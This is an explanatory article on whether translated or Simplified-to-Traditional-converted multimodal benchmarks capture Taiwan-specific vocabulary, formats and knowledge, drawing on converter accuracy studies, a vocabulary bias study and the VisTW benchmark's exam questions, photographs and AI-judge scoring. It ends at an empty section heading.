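# Whether translated or script-converted multimodal benchmarks miss differences between language communities

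## How test questions are translated, converted or written locally

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The best-known ones are in English. To make one for another language community, researchers can translate the English questions (a translated benchmark) or collect new questions, and usually new pictures, from the community (a local benchmark). Translation costs far less. Critics say it misses much of what people in the community would show a model. Defenders reply that it keeps scores comparable and often ranks models in much the same order as a local test would.

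A model with a high score on a Chinese test translated from English may still fail to read a water meter in Taipei. To work out from a photo how much water a household has used, the model has to pick out the relevant digits, know the unit, and answer in the characters used in Taiwan. *VisTW* (Tam, Pai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Taiwan, lists menus and utility meters among the things that cannot be tested properly by converting mainland China's characters to Taiwan's. The translated score may still be useful, because models that read English gauges well may also read Taiwanese ones well. In that case the translated test has proxy validity, meaning that it leads to the same conclusions about models as a local test.

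Many of the scores in this dispute are multiple-choice accuracies, the share of questions on which a model picks the right option. These scores are hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses randomly among *c* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*c*. Under this simple assumption, a model that scores 40% on four-option questions can answer about a fifth of them without guessing. Two models that score 26% and 28% may both be guessing, in which case their order is not evidence that one is better.

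### What each method keeps and what it changes

The simplest method is to translate only the question, leaving the image, the fact being tested and the answer key unchanged. Changpinyo, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *MaXM*, describe the usual example, xGQA, for which human translators put 12,578 English questions about 398 images into seven other languages. The answers stayed in English, as Peinl and Tischler (2025) note in *VLM@school*. *MUST-VQA* (2022) uses the same method for questions about text in images and leaves answers in other languages to future work.

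A fixed answer key stays valid only if the translation preserves the question. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines machine translations of English text-only tests. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, feet had become metres, so the official answer no longer followed. In a French item, "wrong", a moral judgement, had become "faux", a factual one. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an item that is only half in Icelandic and uses the wrong word for "protist" in that half. Translation errors can also raise a model's score. In languages with grammatical gender, a word ending sometimes gives away the right option, which the translation method in *Recovered in Translation* (2026) is meant to prevent.

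When a picture contains text, developers can translate that too and redraw the picture. This works best for charts, because software draws them from data. *POLYCHARTQA* (2025) gives a language model each chart's data file and questions, with instructions to translate only the text that readers see and to translate each term the same way throughout. The numbers, layout and facts stay the same while the lettering and questions change. Scanned exam pages and photographs take more work because someone has to cover the old lettering, as the Japanese benchmark JMMMU did with some of its images.

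Chinese test questions can be converted between scripts, which is simpler than translation. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional ones, and software can replace one set with the other. Plain script conversion keeps the image, the fact being tested, the answer key and the wording, so a mainland term stays in the Taiwanese version, written in Traditional characters.

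A fully local test reuses no questions from other languages. Peinl and Tischler drew on German school books for grades eight to ten to assemble 2,038 questions about 486 images, using only questions written by native speakers. Surprising results on such a test are hard to explain. InternVL3 78B scored 72.2% on the English exam benchmark MMMU but 38.15% on the German questions, behind the much smaller QwenVL2.5 32B at 43.26%. Peinl and Tischler acknowledge that their test alone cannot show whether the German language, the different kind of question or tuning to well-known public benchmarks is responsible.

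Several teams combine these methods. Changpinyo and colleagues started from photographs taken in regions where people speak the target language, because a Thai speaker may not know what a snow cannon is and a French speaker may have no settled name for *xiao long bao*. A program translated the photographs' captions into English, generated English questions and answers from them, and translated the results into the target language. Native speakers then corrected or discarded the questions. In a sample, they rejected between 16% (Hebrew) and 32% (Romanian). *IndicVisionBench* (2025) includes a parallel set of 106 images with captions in English and ten Indian languages. People checked the captions for meaning and cultural fit, so at least this part of the benchmark allows a comparison between languages.

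### Why pictures make translation harder

Unlike a text-only question, a question about an image is only partly translated when its text is, because the image keeps its original writing, objects and layout. If a question about an English shop sign is translated into Chinese, the sign stays in English. *MTVQA* (2024), a multilingual benchmark of questions about text in images, calls this "visual-textual misalignment". The translated question tests whether a model can read English and answer in Chinese, which may be useful to a traveller, but not whether it can read Chinese. *Cross-Lingual Text-Rich Visual Comprehension* reports that accuracy drops significantly when the question and the writing in the image are in different languages. Translating only the question can therefore understate how well a model reads Chinese, or overstate it if the model has seen few Chinese signs.

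Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a Chinese test for *MME-RealWorld* because of problems with translating English questions. They argue that machine translation is often imprecise, and that a Chinese question about a picture with only English text is "not intuitive" as a test of Chinese ability. Their English benchmark has 29,429 questions about 13,366 high-resolution images in five domains.

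MME-RealWorld-CN has 5,917 questions, some translated and some newly written. Satellite images, surveillance footage and views from cars often contain no English, so a subset of the existing questions about them was reused. The images were double-checked for English text, and four bilingual researchers translated the questions and answers. For charts, tables and photographs of text, volunteers wrote questions about newly collected Chinese images. Going by the counts for each domain, 2,598 questions are translations and 3,319 are about new images.

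One test uses both methods, so its scores allow a rough comparison. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of Qwen2-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the perception questions, which ask what is in the image. Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have long replaced them, so only the pattern matters.

| Domain | Chinese items | Qwen2-VL, English | Qwen2-VL, Chinese | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese |
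|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | translated | 44.8 | 38.3 | 28.9 | 23.7 |
| Monitoring | translated | 37.3 | 29.4 | 33.9 | 25.2 |
| Driving | translated | 34.6 | 36.9 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| Text in photographs | new images | 81.4 | 70.3 | 77.7 | 55.9 |
| Diagrams and tables | new images | 70.2 | 89.2 | 46.7 | 54.9 |

In the three translated domains, Qwen2-VL's lead over GPT-4o changes by one to four points between the English and Chinese versions. In both domains with new Chinese pictures, it grows by about eleven. This supports critics of translated tests, but only weakly, because the two versions don't contain the same set of questions. The English scores are averages over the full English set, while the Chinese scores cover either a selection from it or new material. The Chinese charts may have been easier. The benchmark's separate reasoning questions also break the pattern. On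 the monitoring questions, which are translated and use images chosen because they contain no English, GPT-4o falls from 36.5% in English to 20.8% in Chinese, while Qwen2-VL rises from 33.1% to 57.0%. That swing is bigger than any in the table, and writing in the images can't explain it.

### Translation artefacts, and the case for translating anyway

Translation can lower scores even when it introduces no outright errors. In *Translation Deserves Better* (2024), Park and colleagues machine-translated English xGQA questions into German and back, leaving the images and answers unchanged. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 56.91% to 50.37%. Training the models on questions translated the same way raised accuracy on the altered test to 52.81%, which suggests that unfamiliar phrasing caused part of the loss.

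Park and colleagues also had native speakers check 200 Korean questions that had been machine-translated into English. In each case, a model had answered the human-written English version correctly but failed on the machine translation. More than 60% of the translations contained no crucial error. That share probably overstates the role of phrasing, because the sample included only questions that a model trained on translated text could still answer, and such a model will seldom answer a question that has lost its meaning. Most of the twelve models were small and first had to be trained on this kind of question. Park and colleagues saw some effect in later models without that training, but the six-point figure reflects the models of its time.

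Thellmann and colleagues have since measured how actual translation errors affect accuracy in text-only tests. They compared eight models' answers to English questions and to machine translations of them, controlling for whether the model had solved the English original. Accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower when the translation had at least one error. GPT-5.2, which matched human annotators most closely among the systems they tried, flagged such errors in 63% of the translated observations, which implies a loss of roughly 4 points overall.

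The most obvious reason to translate a test is that it takes less work than writing a new one. Nine contributors took from July 2024 to February 2025 to produce the 131 photographs with questions in the free-form part of VisTW, whereas machine translation has put five whole English tests into 20 European languages. Changpinyo and colleagues argue that labelled data is the main bottleneck and that covering all the world's languages will require sharply reducing human work. Translation also makes scores easier to compare across languages. If a model scores 70% on a Danish test and 60% on an unrelated Hungarian one, the Hungarian test may just be harder. With the same questions in both languages, difficulty is at least roughly constant, so the remaining differences are the language and the quality of the translation.

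Defenders can add that translation errors do not affect a ranking if they hurt every model equally. Thellmann and colleagues estimated how their eight models would rank if the translations had no errors, and got almost exactly the observed order. But their statistical analysis used a single term for translation errors, shared by all eight models, so it had little ability to detect whether the errors hurt some models more than others. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites Zhang and Toral's 2019 finding that translated test sets can change the order of machine translation systems.

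### Four differences that a test can miss

The household in Taipei also gets a water bill, and a model can fail on it in several ways that need different tests. One kind of failure involves orthography, the characters and spelling conventions a community uses. A model that has mostly seen Simplified text may misread the Traditional characters on the bill, or read them correctly and then reply in Simplified ones. Tam, Shih and colleagues (2026) call this character mixing in *VisTW*, the later, published version of the benchmark, and found contamination of 3% to 19% in leading models. A test that scores only the chosen option doesn't detect this mixing.

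Converting a mainland question into traditional characters leaves its mainland vocabulary in place. Taiwanese water bills, for example, measure usage in *dù* (one *dù* is a cubic metre), while mainland bills usually use tonnes or cubic metres. A model can answer every converted question correctly without having seen the Taiwanese term.

Formats are the layouts and conventions of documents, signs and forms. Official documents in Taiwan commonly count years from the founding of the Republic of China, so 2026 is year 115. A translator working from an English invoice has no reason to introduce such a date, and an invoice redrawn with Traditional Chinese text would still have an English format.

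Local knowledge is information that the picture does not contain. One VisTW question concerns the seats on the Taipei metro, which come in two shades of blue; the dark ones are priority seats. Skill at reading characters does not help answer this question. A wrong answer about a bill or a train carriage rarely shows which of these four things went wrong. An experiment can separate them only if it changes one and holds the others constant.

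## Converting Simplified Chinese test items to Traditional Chinese

Script conversion changes little besides a test's written characters. Because of this, it is the easiest way to adapt a mainland Chinese test for Taiwan, and it is also easy to see what the converted test misses.

The split between the two scripts dates from 1956, when the government in Beijing published a scheme that reduced the strokes in many common characters, mainly to make reading and writing easier to learn. The scheme's 1964 list has 2,274 simplified characters. Singapore later adopted the mainland forms. The scheme did not apply in Taiwan, which had a rival government, or in Hong Kong and Macau, which were then under British and Portuguese rule, so all three kept Traditional characters.

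A and Augenstein (2020), in *2kenize*, call converting Simplified Chinese to Traditional a common first step in Chinese language processing, and an especially useful one for people who work on Traditional Chinese, which has less data. *The Past Mistake is the Future Wisdom* (2022), a study of programs that correct Chinese spelling, converted three Traditional test sets to Simplified in order to use exactly the same test data as earlier methods. Defenders of translated tests also give comparability as their reason.

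### How a converter works

A converter starts with a character table, which pairs each Simplified character with a Traditional one, such as 标 with 標. Such a table is nearly enough for converting Traditional to Simplified, because most characters have a single counterpart. Converting Simplified to Traditional is harder because the simplification reform merged some characters. 发 replaced both 發 (to issue or develop) and 髮 (hair), and 后 now stands for both 後 (behind) and 后 (empress). A and Augenstein cite a 1999 analysis in which 12% of Simplified characters had more than one Traditional counterpart. A character table alone can only pick a default for these, usually the more common counterpart.

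The surrounding word determines the right character in most such cases, so converters add a phrase table of whole words and their conversions, such as 发展 → 發展 (develop) and 护发 → 護髮 (haircare). But Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program also needs to work out where each word begins and ends. *2kenize* gives the example 维护发展中国家共同利益, "safeguard the common interests of developing countries", where the second and third characters also form 护发. A program that matches 护发 first puts the character for hair, 髮, at the start of "developing".

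Two further layers handle regional differences. One chooses between variants of the same Traditional character, such as 裡 ("inside") in Taiwan and 裏 in Hong Kong. The other replaces whole words, such as 鼠标, the mainland word for a computer mouse, which is 滑鼠 in Taiwan. A character table would only produce 鼠標, the mainland word in Traditional characters.

The open-source program *Open Chinese Convert* (OpenCC) covers all of these layers. *Beyond the Void* (2010), its developer's website, lists one-to-many characters, variants and regional words as separate problems. OpenCC has separate settings for general Traditional Chinese, Taiwan's standard and Hong Kong's. Replacing regional words is optional, so two research teams that both "converted with OpenCC" may have produced rather different tests.

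### One question, layer by layer

An invented test question uses a photograph of a 2025 invoice from a mainland greengrocer, which lists 2斤 of 土豆 (potatoes). The question is how many grams the potatoes weigh, and the options are 600, 1,000, 1,200 and 2,000. The correct answer is 1,000, because one *jīn* (斤) on the mainland is 500 grams.

| Stage | Text of the question |
|---|---|
| Simplified original | 发票上的土豆重多少克? |
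| After the character and phrase tables | 發票上的土豆重多少克? |
| After a regional vocabulary table | 發票上的馬鈴薯重多少克? |

The characters cause no trouble here. Only the first one has to change, and 發 is the right choice in the word for invoice.

Vocabulary is harder to convert. The mainland word for potato, 土豆, is written the same in both scripts, so script conversion leaves it unchanged. But in Taiwan, potatoes are called 馬鈴薯, and 土豆 can mean peanuts. Software companies also leave such words unconverted. In the bug report *Vegetable name mismatch (additional info)*, a player of the video game Icarus complains that its Traditional Chinese version uses the mainland names for potato and another vegetable.

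A vocabulary table can correct the wording of the question, but it also makes the question harder. In the plain conversion, the question and the invoice both contain 土豆, so a model can find the right line by matching characters, however it interprets the word. After the correction, the question has 馬鈴薯 and the invoice still has 土豆, so the model has to recognize that both words refer to the same vegetable. The added difficulty comes from reading a mainland invoice, which a test for Taiwan doesn't particularly need to cover.

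One *jīn* is 600 grams in Taiwan, so someone who applies the local weight gets 1,200, which is also among the options. The answer key is still right, but only because the invoice comes from the mainland, so the question now partly tests whether the test-taker notices the invoice's origin. Converting the characters more accurately would not help, since 斤 is correct in both places.

Script conversion also doesn't adapt the date. A Taiwanese invoice from the same year would show the year as 114, following the Republic of China calendar, but a converter copies the digits 2025. The answer key to a question about the year would still be correct, but the question wouldn't test whether the model can read a Taiwanese date.

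Finally, the writing in the photograph stays Simplified. A model can answer the converted question without reading a single Traditional character in the image.

Better converters can therefore fix wrong characters, wrong variants and many mainland words in the question, but they cannot fix units, dates, facts or pictures. They also cannot fix questions about the characters themselves. The character for "door" has three strokes in Simplified (门) and eight in Traditional (門), so the original answer to a question about its stroke count would be wrong after conversion.

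*Domain-shift Conditioning using Adaptable Filtering via Hierarchical Embeddings* (2020) points out that converting spelling tests from Traditional to Simplified Chinese can remove the errors that programs are supposed to find. For example, 周末 ("weekend") is an error in Traditional Chinese, where the first character should be 週, but it is correct in Simplified, so the converted sentence has nothing left to correct. The conversion also changed which errors the programs had to deal with. The programs' lists of easily confused characters covered more than 75% of the errors in the Traditional training data but only 60% in the Simplified version, and one method that relied on these lists did much worse as a result.

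### How often converters make mistakes

A and Augenstein tested several converters on 12,000 Traditional Chinese sentences, 3,000 each from Hong Kong literature, Hong Kong news, Taiwanese literature and Taiwanese news. They converted the sentences to Simplified with OpenCC, had annotators correct the results by hand, and then measured how accurately each converter restored the Traditional text. A sentence counted as correct only if every character was right, which is a strict standard for passages of about 200 characters.

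OpenCC converted 85.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 72.6% for Mafan and 55.6% for Hanziconv, two simpler programs. A and Augenstein's method reached 92.4%. It uses language models of both scripts to choose the most probable way to divide a sentence into words and convert them. OpenCC has changed since 2020, and its current project page mentions options for segmentation and ambiguities, so its score may not describe the present version.

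For a test developer, 85.3% is better than it sounds. If errors are spread evenly through the text, about 4% of 50-character questions would contain one. Machine translation seems much worse, judging by the error rate in the tests Thellmann and colleagues examined, although the two rates measure different things. A wrong character also tends to do less damage than a wrong translation, because a reader can usually guess the word. There is a good case for script conversion if only character errors are considered.

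These accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well converters handle vocabulary, though. The sentences came from Hong Kong and Taiwan, so their Simplified versions mostly kept local words. A question written on the mainland would use mainland words, and a converter could get every character right without replacing any of those words.

Replacing words introduces its own errors. On the page for ZHTW, a rival *Simplified/HK Traditional to Taiwan Traditional Chinese Converter*, the developer reports that OpenCC turns 权限 ("access rights") into 許可權. The correct Taiwanese form is 權限. ZHTW's stated policy is to convert too little rather than convert wrongly. Its developer has an interest in the comparison, but the problem is real. For example, a table that always replaces 土豆 with 馬鈴薯 would also rename Tudou (土豆), a mainland video site.

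Traditional Chinese vocabulary also differs between Taiwan and Hong Kong. "Quality" is 质量 on the mainland, 品質 in Taiwan and 質素 in Hong Kong. Taiwanese pupils go from 國中 (junior high school) to 高中 (senior high school), while Hong Kong uses 中學 for both. Some wording in a test converted with Taiwanese settings would therefore seem foreign in Hong Kong, and vice versa.

Hong Kong writing also mixes in Cantonese, and according to its documentation, OpenCC does not translate between Mandarin and Cantonese. OpenCC correctly converted 20.5% of the sentences containing Cantonese, but there were only 34 of these among the 12,000 sentences, too few for a precise estimate. One of them was about Kennedy, and OpenCC kept the mainland version of his name (肯尼迪) instead of changing it to the Hong Kong version (甘迺迪). Overall, its accuracy ranged from 83.4% on Hong Kong news to 88.5% on Taiwanese news, so the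 gap between the two places is small for standard written Chinese.

### Do models know the Taiwanese words?

Leftover mainland vocabulary matters more if models are weaker on the Taiwanese words. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, tested this with text-only prompts. They used 110 things that have different names on the mainland and in Taiwan, taken from a 2014 book of vocabulary from both sides, after dropping four terms that none of their three Taiwanese reviewers considered common. They gave each model a definition of each thing and asked for the one word that fits it, 15 times in Simplified and 15 times in Traditional characters, for 1,650 answers per model and script. They ran the 11 models between October 2024 and May 2025.

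Each definition appeared in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese, with the same content. The correct answer was the mainland term for a Simplified prompt and the Taiwanese term for a Traditional one. Lyu and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it was the other region's term, and as incorrect if it was neither term.

A mainland term written in Traditional characters also counted as misaligned. In the book, for example, the Taiwanese word for a metro is 捷運 and the mainland word is 地铁, so a model that answered a Traditional prompt with 地鐵 was misaligned. Script conversion alone turns 地铁 into 地鐵, so a converted test with 地鐵 in its answer key would mark correct an answer that Lyu and colleagues counted as a failure.

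Ten of the 11 models gave significantly more correct answers to Simplified prompts, while Breeze, a model built for Traditional Chinese, did about equally well with both. All 11 gave more misaligned answers to Traditional prompts. On average, models gave misaligned answers in at least three of 15 attempts for 37.5 of the 110 terms when the prompt was Traditional, compared with 4.4 terms when it was Simplified. The term for "metro" is an extreme case. The models answered 地铁 in 148 of 165 attempts when given the Simplified definition. When given the Traditional definition, they answered with the Taiwanese term, 捷運, three times and the mainland term 129 times.

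Lyu and colleagues grouped the models by the main language of their training data. Their term-by-term results give the following counts for Traditional prompts.

| Main training language | Misaligned terms out of 110 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| English | DeepSeek-R1 72, GPT-4o 52, GPT-4 42, GPT-3.5 36, Llama-3-70B 29, Llama-3-8B 20 | 42 |
| Simplified Chinese | Baichuan-2 45, Qwen-1.5 42, ChatGLM-2 26 | 38 |
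| Traditional Chinese | Taiwan-LLM 31, Breeze 16 | 24 |

Placing DeepSeek-R1 in the English group is debatable because it comes from a Chinese company. If it moved to the Simplified Chinese group, the averages would be 36 for English and 46 for Simplified Chinese. The models built for Traditional Chinese would still have the lowest average, but there are only two of them.

A model can produce few misaligned terms and still have poor Taiwanese vocabulary. Breeze and GPT-4o both gave the Taiwanese term in about 22% of their answers to Traditional prompts. Breeze produced far fewer misaligned terms than GPT-4o mostly because nearly two thirds of its answers were neither region's term. Small models from 2023 and 2024 often failed to work out what the definition described, which also kept them from giving the mainland name.

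The larger models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, had about the same share of incorrect answers in both scripts. They recognised the thing equally often but used different names for it. This suggests that the Traditional script itself was not much of an obstacle for these models, and that a converted test, which mainly changes the script, would find little difference between the two versions and miss the gap in vocabulary.

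### How far the result goes

Some of the misaligned answers would seem normal to a Taiwanese reader. 自行車, the supposedly mainland word for bicycle, is common in Taiwan, and people there use 地鐵 for metros abroad. Nine of the 11 models were misaligned on "bicycle". Lyu and colleagues searched public text collections to check whether usage had converged since 2014. The Taiwanese terms were on average still more frequent than the mainland ones in all five Traditional Chinese collections. The overall pattern therefore probably holds, but 37.5 is probably somewhat too high as a count of real mistakes.

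Lyu and colleagues also wrote their Traditional prompts in Simplified Chinese first, then converted everything except the regional terms with a Python package. Three native speakers from Taiwan checked the prompts for unusual wording and approved them all. Still, many definitions came from mainland reference works, and the style of those definitions might lead a model to answer with a mainland word. The main prompt also contains 爲 instead of Taiwan's standard 為, but this probably made no difference, because a reworded prompt with the standard character gave nearly identical results.

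A more basic limit is that the task measures which word a model produces, and a model that writes 地鐵 may understand 捷運. The results show that models with similar comprehension in both scripts can still use mainland vocabulary when they address Taiwanese users. This is a different problem from character mixing, in which the characters are Simplified. Most benchmark questions test reading, so the results do not show that accuracy would drop if a converted test used Taiwanese vocabulary.

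Lyu and colleagues think training data is the main reason for the vocabulary gap. They could not inspect the models' training data, so they counted terms in nine public text collections. For terms that were often misaligned, the mainland versions appeared 1.3 times as often as the Taiwanese ones in the Traditional Chinese Wikipedia. For the remaining terms, the ratio was 0.15. The other four Traditional collections showed the same tendency. This fits their explanation, but it is a correlation in substitute data, and no one retrained a model on more Taiwanese text to see whether the gap closed.

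A second task showed the opposite bias. The models had to pick the best-qualified employee from ten mainland and ten Taiwanese names, with no other information, and most chose Taiwanese names more often. When the names were the same and only the script differed, most models chose the Simplified versions more often.

The other two proposed causes come from this hiring task. One is a preference for particular characters, as models tended to choose the name whose surname they also rated as the more probable text. The other is tokenisation, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. Most models split the same name into more pieces in Traditional characters than in Simplified ones, which usually happens with text that is rarer in the training data. Lyu and colleagues describe both as partial explanations that are hard to separate from training data, since the data shapes the preferences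 and the tokeniser.

All of this evidence is text-only, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. No model had to read 捷運 on a station sign or find the total on a Taiwanese invoice. The results therefore support only part of the case against converted tests. They show that a model can still understand text after a change of script while using another region's vocabulary. Testing whether models also read Taiwanese images worse than mainland ones would require images from Taiwan.

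## VisTW: exam questions and photographs collected in Taiwan

VisTW includes pictures from Taiwan, which the study by Lyu and colleagues lacks. One part of the benchmark has multiple-choice questions about figures from Taiwanese exams. For the other, people in Taiwan supplied photographs with questions that models answer in their own words. Its developers, who published it in 2025 and revised it in 2026, make the most direct case against converted tests. They argue that mapping Simplified characters to Traditional ones cannot evaluate Taiwan-specific terminology, formats and knowledge.

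### What a converter cannot add

The main issue is coverage. A converter works only on existing questions, and the questions in a mainland test are about mainland pictures. If none of those pictures shows a Taiwanese menu, the converted test can't measure how often a model misreads one, no matter how many questions it contains.

Menus show what script conversion can miss, because dishes have local names. In Taiwan, an oyster omelette is 蚵仔煎, a name from Taiwanese Hokkien. In Xiamen, in mainland China, the same dish is 海蛎煎. A script converter turns this into 海蠣煎, which is not the name a customer in Tainan would see on a menu.

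Other examples support the critics less, because questions about local subjects are not always hard for models. A metro map shows its lines and station names, so a model that can read small Traditional characters and follow coloured lines needs little knowledge of Taipei. The question about the two shades of blue on metro seats does require local knowledge, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the American company Anthropic, answered it correctly and suggested checking the official guide. Another of the developers' examples is a photograph of fireworks at Taipei 101, once the tallest building in the world. The model had to say where the building is and when the photograph might have been taken, and its answer (New Year's Eve) earned full marks.

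Text-only tests show this on a larger scale. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, make the same argument as VisTW's developers, writing that Taiwan's written Chinese "is not a font variant of Chinese" and that Taiwan has its own calendar, legal system, place names and vocabulary. They assembled 1,696 questions about everyday Taiwan, such as who designed the Weiwuying arts centre and what the metro's rules say about drinking water. Seven models scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on these questions, which were chosen to be hard for them. Within six weeks the best models had passed that range, and 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard now score above 74.6%, the best of them at 91.6%. The gap in coverage is therefore a reason to test models on local questions, but it doesn't mean that they will fail them.

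Despite the gap, a converted test might still have proxy validity and lead to the same choice between two models. VisTW's results are relevant to that possibility.

### Exam questions that depend on a figure

The exam part has 3,795 test questions in 21 subjects, taken from official exams held between 2013 and 2024. Another 869 questions are for validation, and five per subject are for development. The largest subjects are electronic circuits (388 questions), arts (385), sociology (348) and natural science (303). Accounting, music, navigation, Chinese literature and several others have 100 each.

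One accounting question shows a table of unpaid customer bills, grouped by how long they have been overdue, with an expected loss rate for each group. The text gives the company's other figures and asks how much credit loss it should record for the year. A model has to read five amounts and five rates from the picture, multiply each amount by its rate, and add the results to get $37,965. It then has to add the existing $970 deficit in the loss allowance, which gives $38,935. The text also mentions $35,680 in bills that the company has already written off, which are not needed in this calculation.

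Little of this is specific to Taiwan. A mainland accounting question converted to Traditional characters would test nearly the same skill, but the vocabulary would differ. The loss allowance is 備抵損失 here, while mainland textbooks usually call it 坏账准备.

Mathematics, the natural sciences, engineering, medicine and navigation account for about 2,660 of the 3,795 questions, or 70%. Most of these probably cover material that is the same everywhere. The remaining 1,130 or so, in subjects such as geography, sociology and Chinese literature, can draw more on local knowledge, but a sociology question about a standard theory could also appear in a Beijing exam. The exam part is therefore local more in its origin and wording than in its subject matter.

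VisTW covers questions that depend on figures, which text-only exam benchmarks have to leave out. Huang and colleagues built a second test from fifteen years of Taiwan's national exams and removed 6,113 questions because they depended on a figure. When they reread all 148 subjects, they withdrew another 2,180 questions, about 86% of them for the same reason. Dentistry and electronics lost the most questions, and both fields are well represented in VisTW.

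Official exams also have reliable answer keys, which is an advantage over machine translation. Huang and colleagues compared the official answers across 31,312 groups of questions that were repeated in the national exams from year to year, and the answers agreed in 99.91% of the groups. Of the 27 disagreements, only two were real conflicts between keys for a complete question. The answer keys for the exams used in VisTW may be somewhat less reliable, but the questions did not have to be translated.

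### How the photographs were collected

Contributors to the photograph part uploaded each picture to a Discord bot with a question and a reference answer. The bot opened a thread for each picture, where people could correct the reference answer as often as they liked. This part had 131 items in the 2025 version and 141 in 2026. Contributors came from several parts of Taiwan, but most lived in Taipei, so the pictures are skewed towards the capital.

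The developers asked for realistic situations in which someone might need help, for example because of poor eyesight. They banned pictures showing names, private individuals' faces, Wi-Fi passwords or home addresses. These rules are sensible for a public data set, but they weaken the coverage argument. Household water bills, prescriptions and letters from the tax office normally include a name or an address, so some of the most characteristically Taiwanese documents are the hardest to include.

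Contributors were also told to make the questions challenging for vision-language models, and a chat command showed them how two models' answers scored. When both models succeeded, contributors had a reason to look for something harder. The average score therefore does not estimate how often a model fails an ordinary user in Taiwan, and it may be a little unfair to whichever models the contributors tried.

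Selecting questions for difficulty does not necessarily distort a ranking. Huang and colleagues tested this on their own questions about everyday Taiwan, which they had also chosen for being difficult. They repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time, and scored that model on the selected questions. Selection lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, but the left-out models ranked in the same order as on the full set. VisTW has far fewer photographs than they had questions, and its contributors followed no fixed selection rule, so this is only weak evidence about VisTW.

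### How an AI judge scores the answers

Free-text answers can't be checked against a key of letters, so the developers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. Each answer starts at 10 points and loses one or two for each factual error, one or two for missing information, one for poor organisation and one for unsuitable extra explanation. Only accurate, complete and clear answers get full marks, and answers that are mostly wrong get 0 or 1.

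The judge's scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. That makes the judge good enough for comparing averages over many answers, but less reliable for deciding whether one answer deserves a 6 or an 8. The correlation also wouldn't show whether the judge consistently scored answers higher than people did, because it measures only whether high scores go with high ratings.

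A judge that scores some models more leniently than others is a bigger concern. Google will eventually withdraw Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the developers tested a replacement judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 72B, whose weights anyone can download. Both judges scored the same four models.

| Model scored | Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | Qwen2.5-VL 72B as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.15 | 6.65 | +0.50 |
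| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4.87 | 6.18 | +1.31 |
| Breeze2-8B | 3.14 | 4.12 | +0.98 |
| Breeze2-3B | 2.90 | 4.07 | +1.17 |

Qwen gave all four models higher scores than Gemini did, with the largest increase for itself and the smallest for Gemini. Simple leniency towards weak answers doesn't explain this, because the two Breeze models should then have gained the most. Four models are too few, however, to prove that judges favour themselves. The ranking was the same under both judges, but Gemini's lead over Qwen was 1.28 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.47 with Qwen.

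The developers then fitted a linear mapping to align the Qwen judge's scores with the Gemini judge's. This lowered Qwen's own score to 5.12 and Gemini's to 5.73, leaving Gemini 0.61 ahead, still only half the lead the Gemini judge had given it. The rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.799 to 0.807, because a linear mapping mostly keeps scores in the same order.

The small number of photographs also adds uncertainty. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of about three points, its average over 131 answers has a standard error of about 0.26. The gap of 0.24 between the two Breeze models would then be too small to show that the larger one is better.

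### The 2025 results

The scores from the first version are now mainly of historical interest. On the exam part, with instructions to reason step by step, Gemini 2.0 Pro reached 66.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.0%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (60.2%), GPT-4o (57.6%) and Qwen2.5-VL 72B (50.2%). Without those instructions, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell to 52.1%, close to Claude's 51.9%. That drop is larger than the gap between most of these models. Many smaller models gained nothing from reasoning, and some did slightly worse. The developers suspect that these models' weaker vision leads to more mistakes when they write long answers.

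For four models the developers also measured a text-only baseline, the score when a model gets the question without its picture.

| Model | Exam, with image | Exam, text only | Photographs, with image | Photographs, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 50% | 32% | 5.92 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 41% | 33% | 4.74 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 33% | 26% | 4.18 | 1.85 |
| InternVL2.5-4B | 33% | 29% | 3.60 | 1.29 |

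The text-only exam scores are not far above chance, so most of the questions need their figures. After an adjustment for guessing, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite could answer about 9% of the questions without the figures and 33% with them. InternVL2.5-4B gained only four points from seeing the figures, so for a model that weak, the exam measures background knowledge and luck about as much as sight. The questions about photographs depend more clearly on vision, since every model lost more than half of its score without the images.

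The developers also compared models' scores on the VisTW exam questions with their scores on two older exam benchmarks, the English MMMU and the mainland Chinese CMMU. They used only a selection of models to save money. Models that did well on MMMU or CMMU tended to do well on VisTW too, with some exceptions, but they did relatively better on the older benchmarks.

This correlation is weak evidence for relying on translated tests, because the models ranged from very small to much larger, and a very small model will score below a very large one on almost any exam. A developer in Taipei wants to know which of two similar models is better, and the exceptions to the correlation matter most for that choice. MMMU and CMMU also have different questions from VisTW, so the lower scores on VisTW could come from harder questions, Taiwanese wording or Traditional characters in the figures. Researchers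 working on Nordic and Baltic languages have tested more directly whether scores on translated tests predict scores on local ones.

### Do models built for Traditional Chinese do worse?

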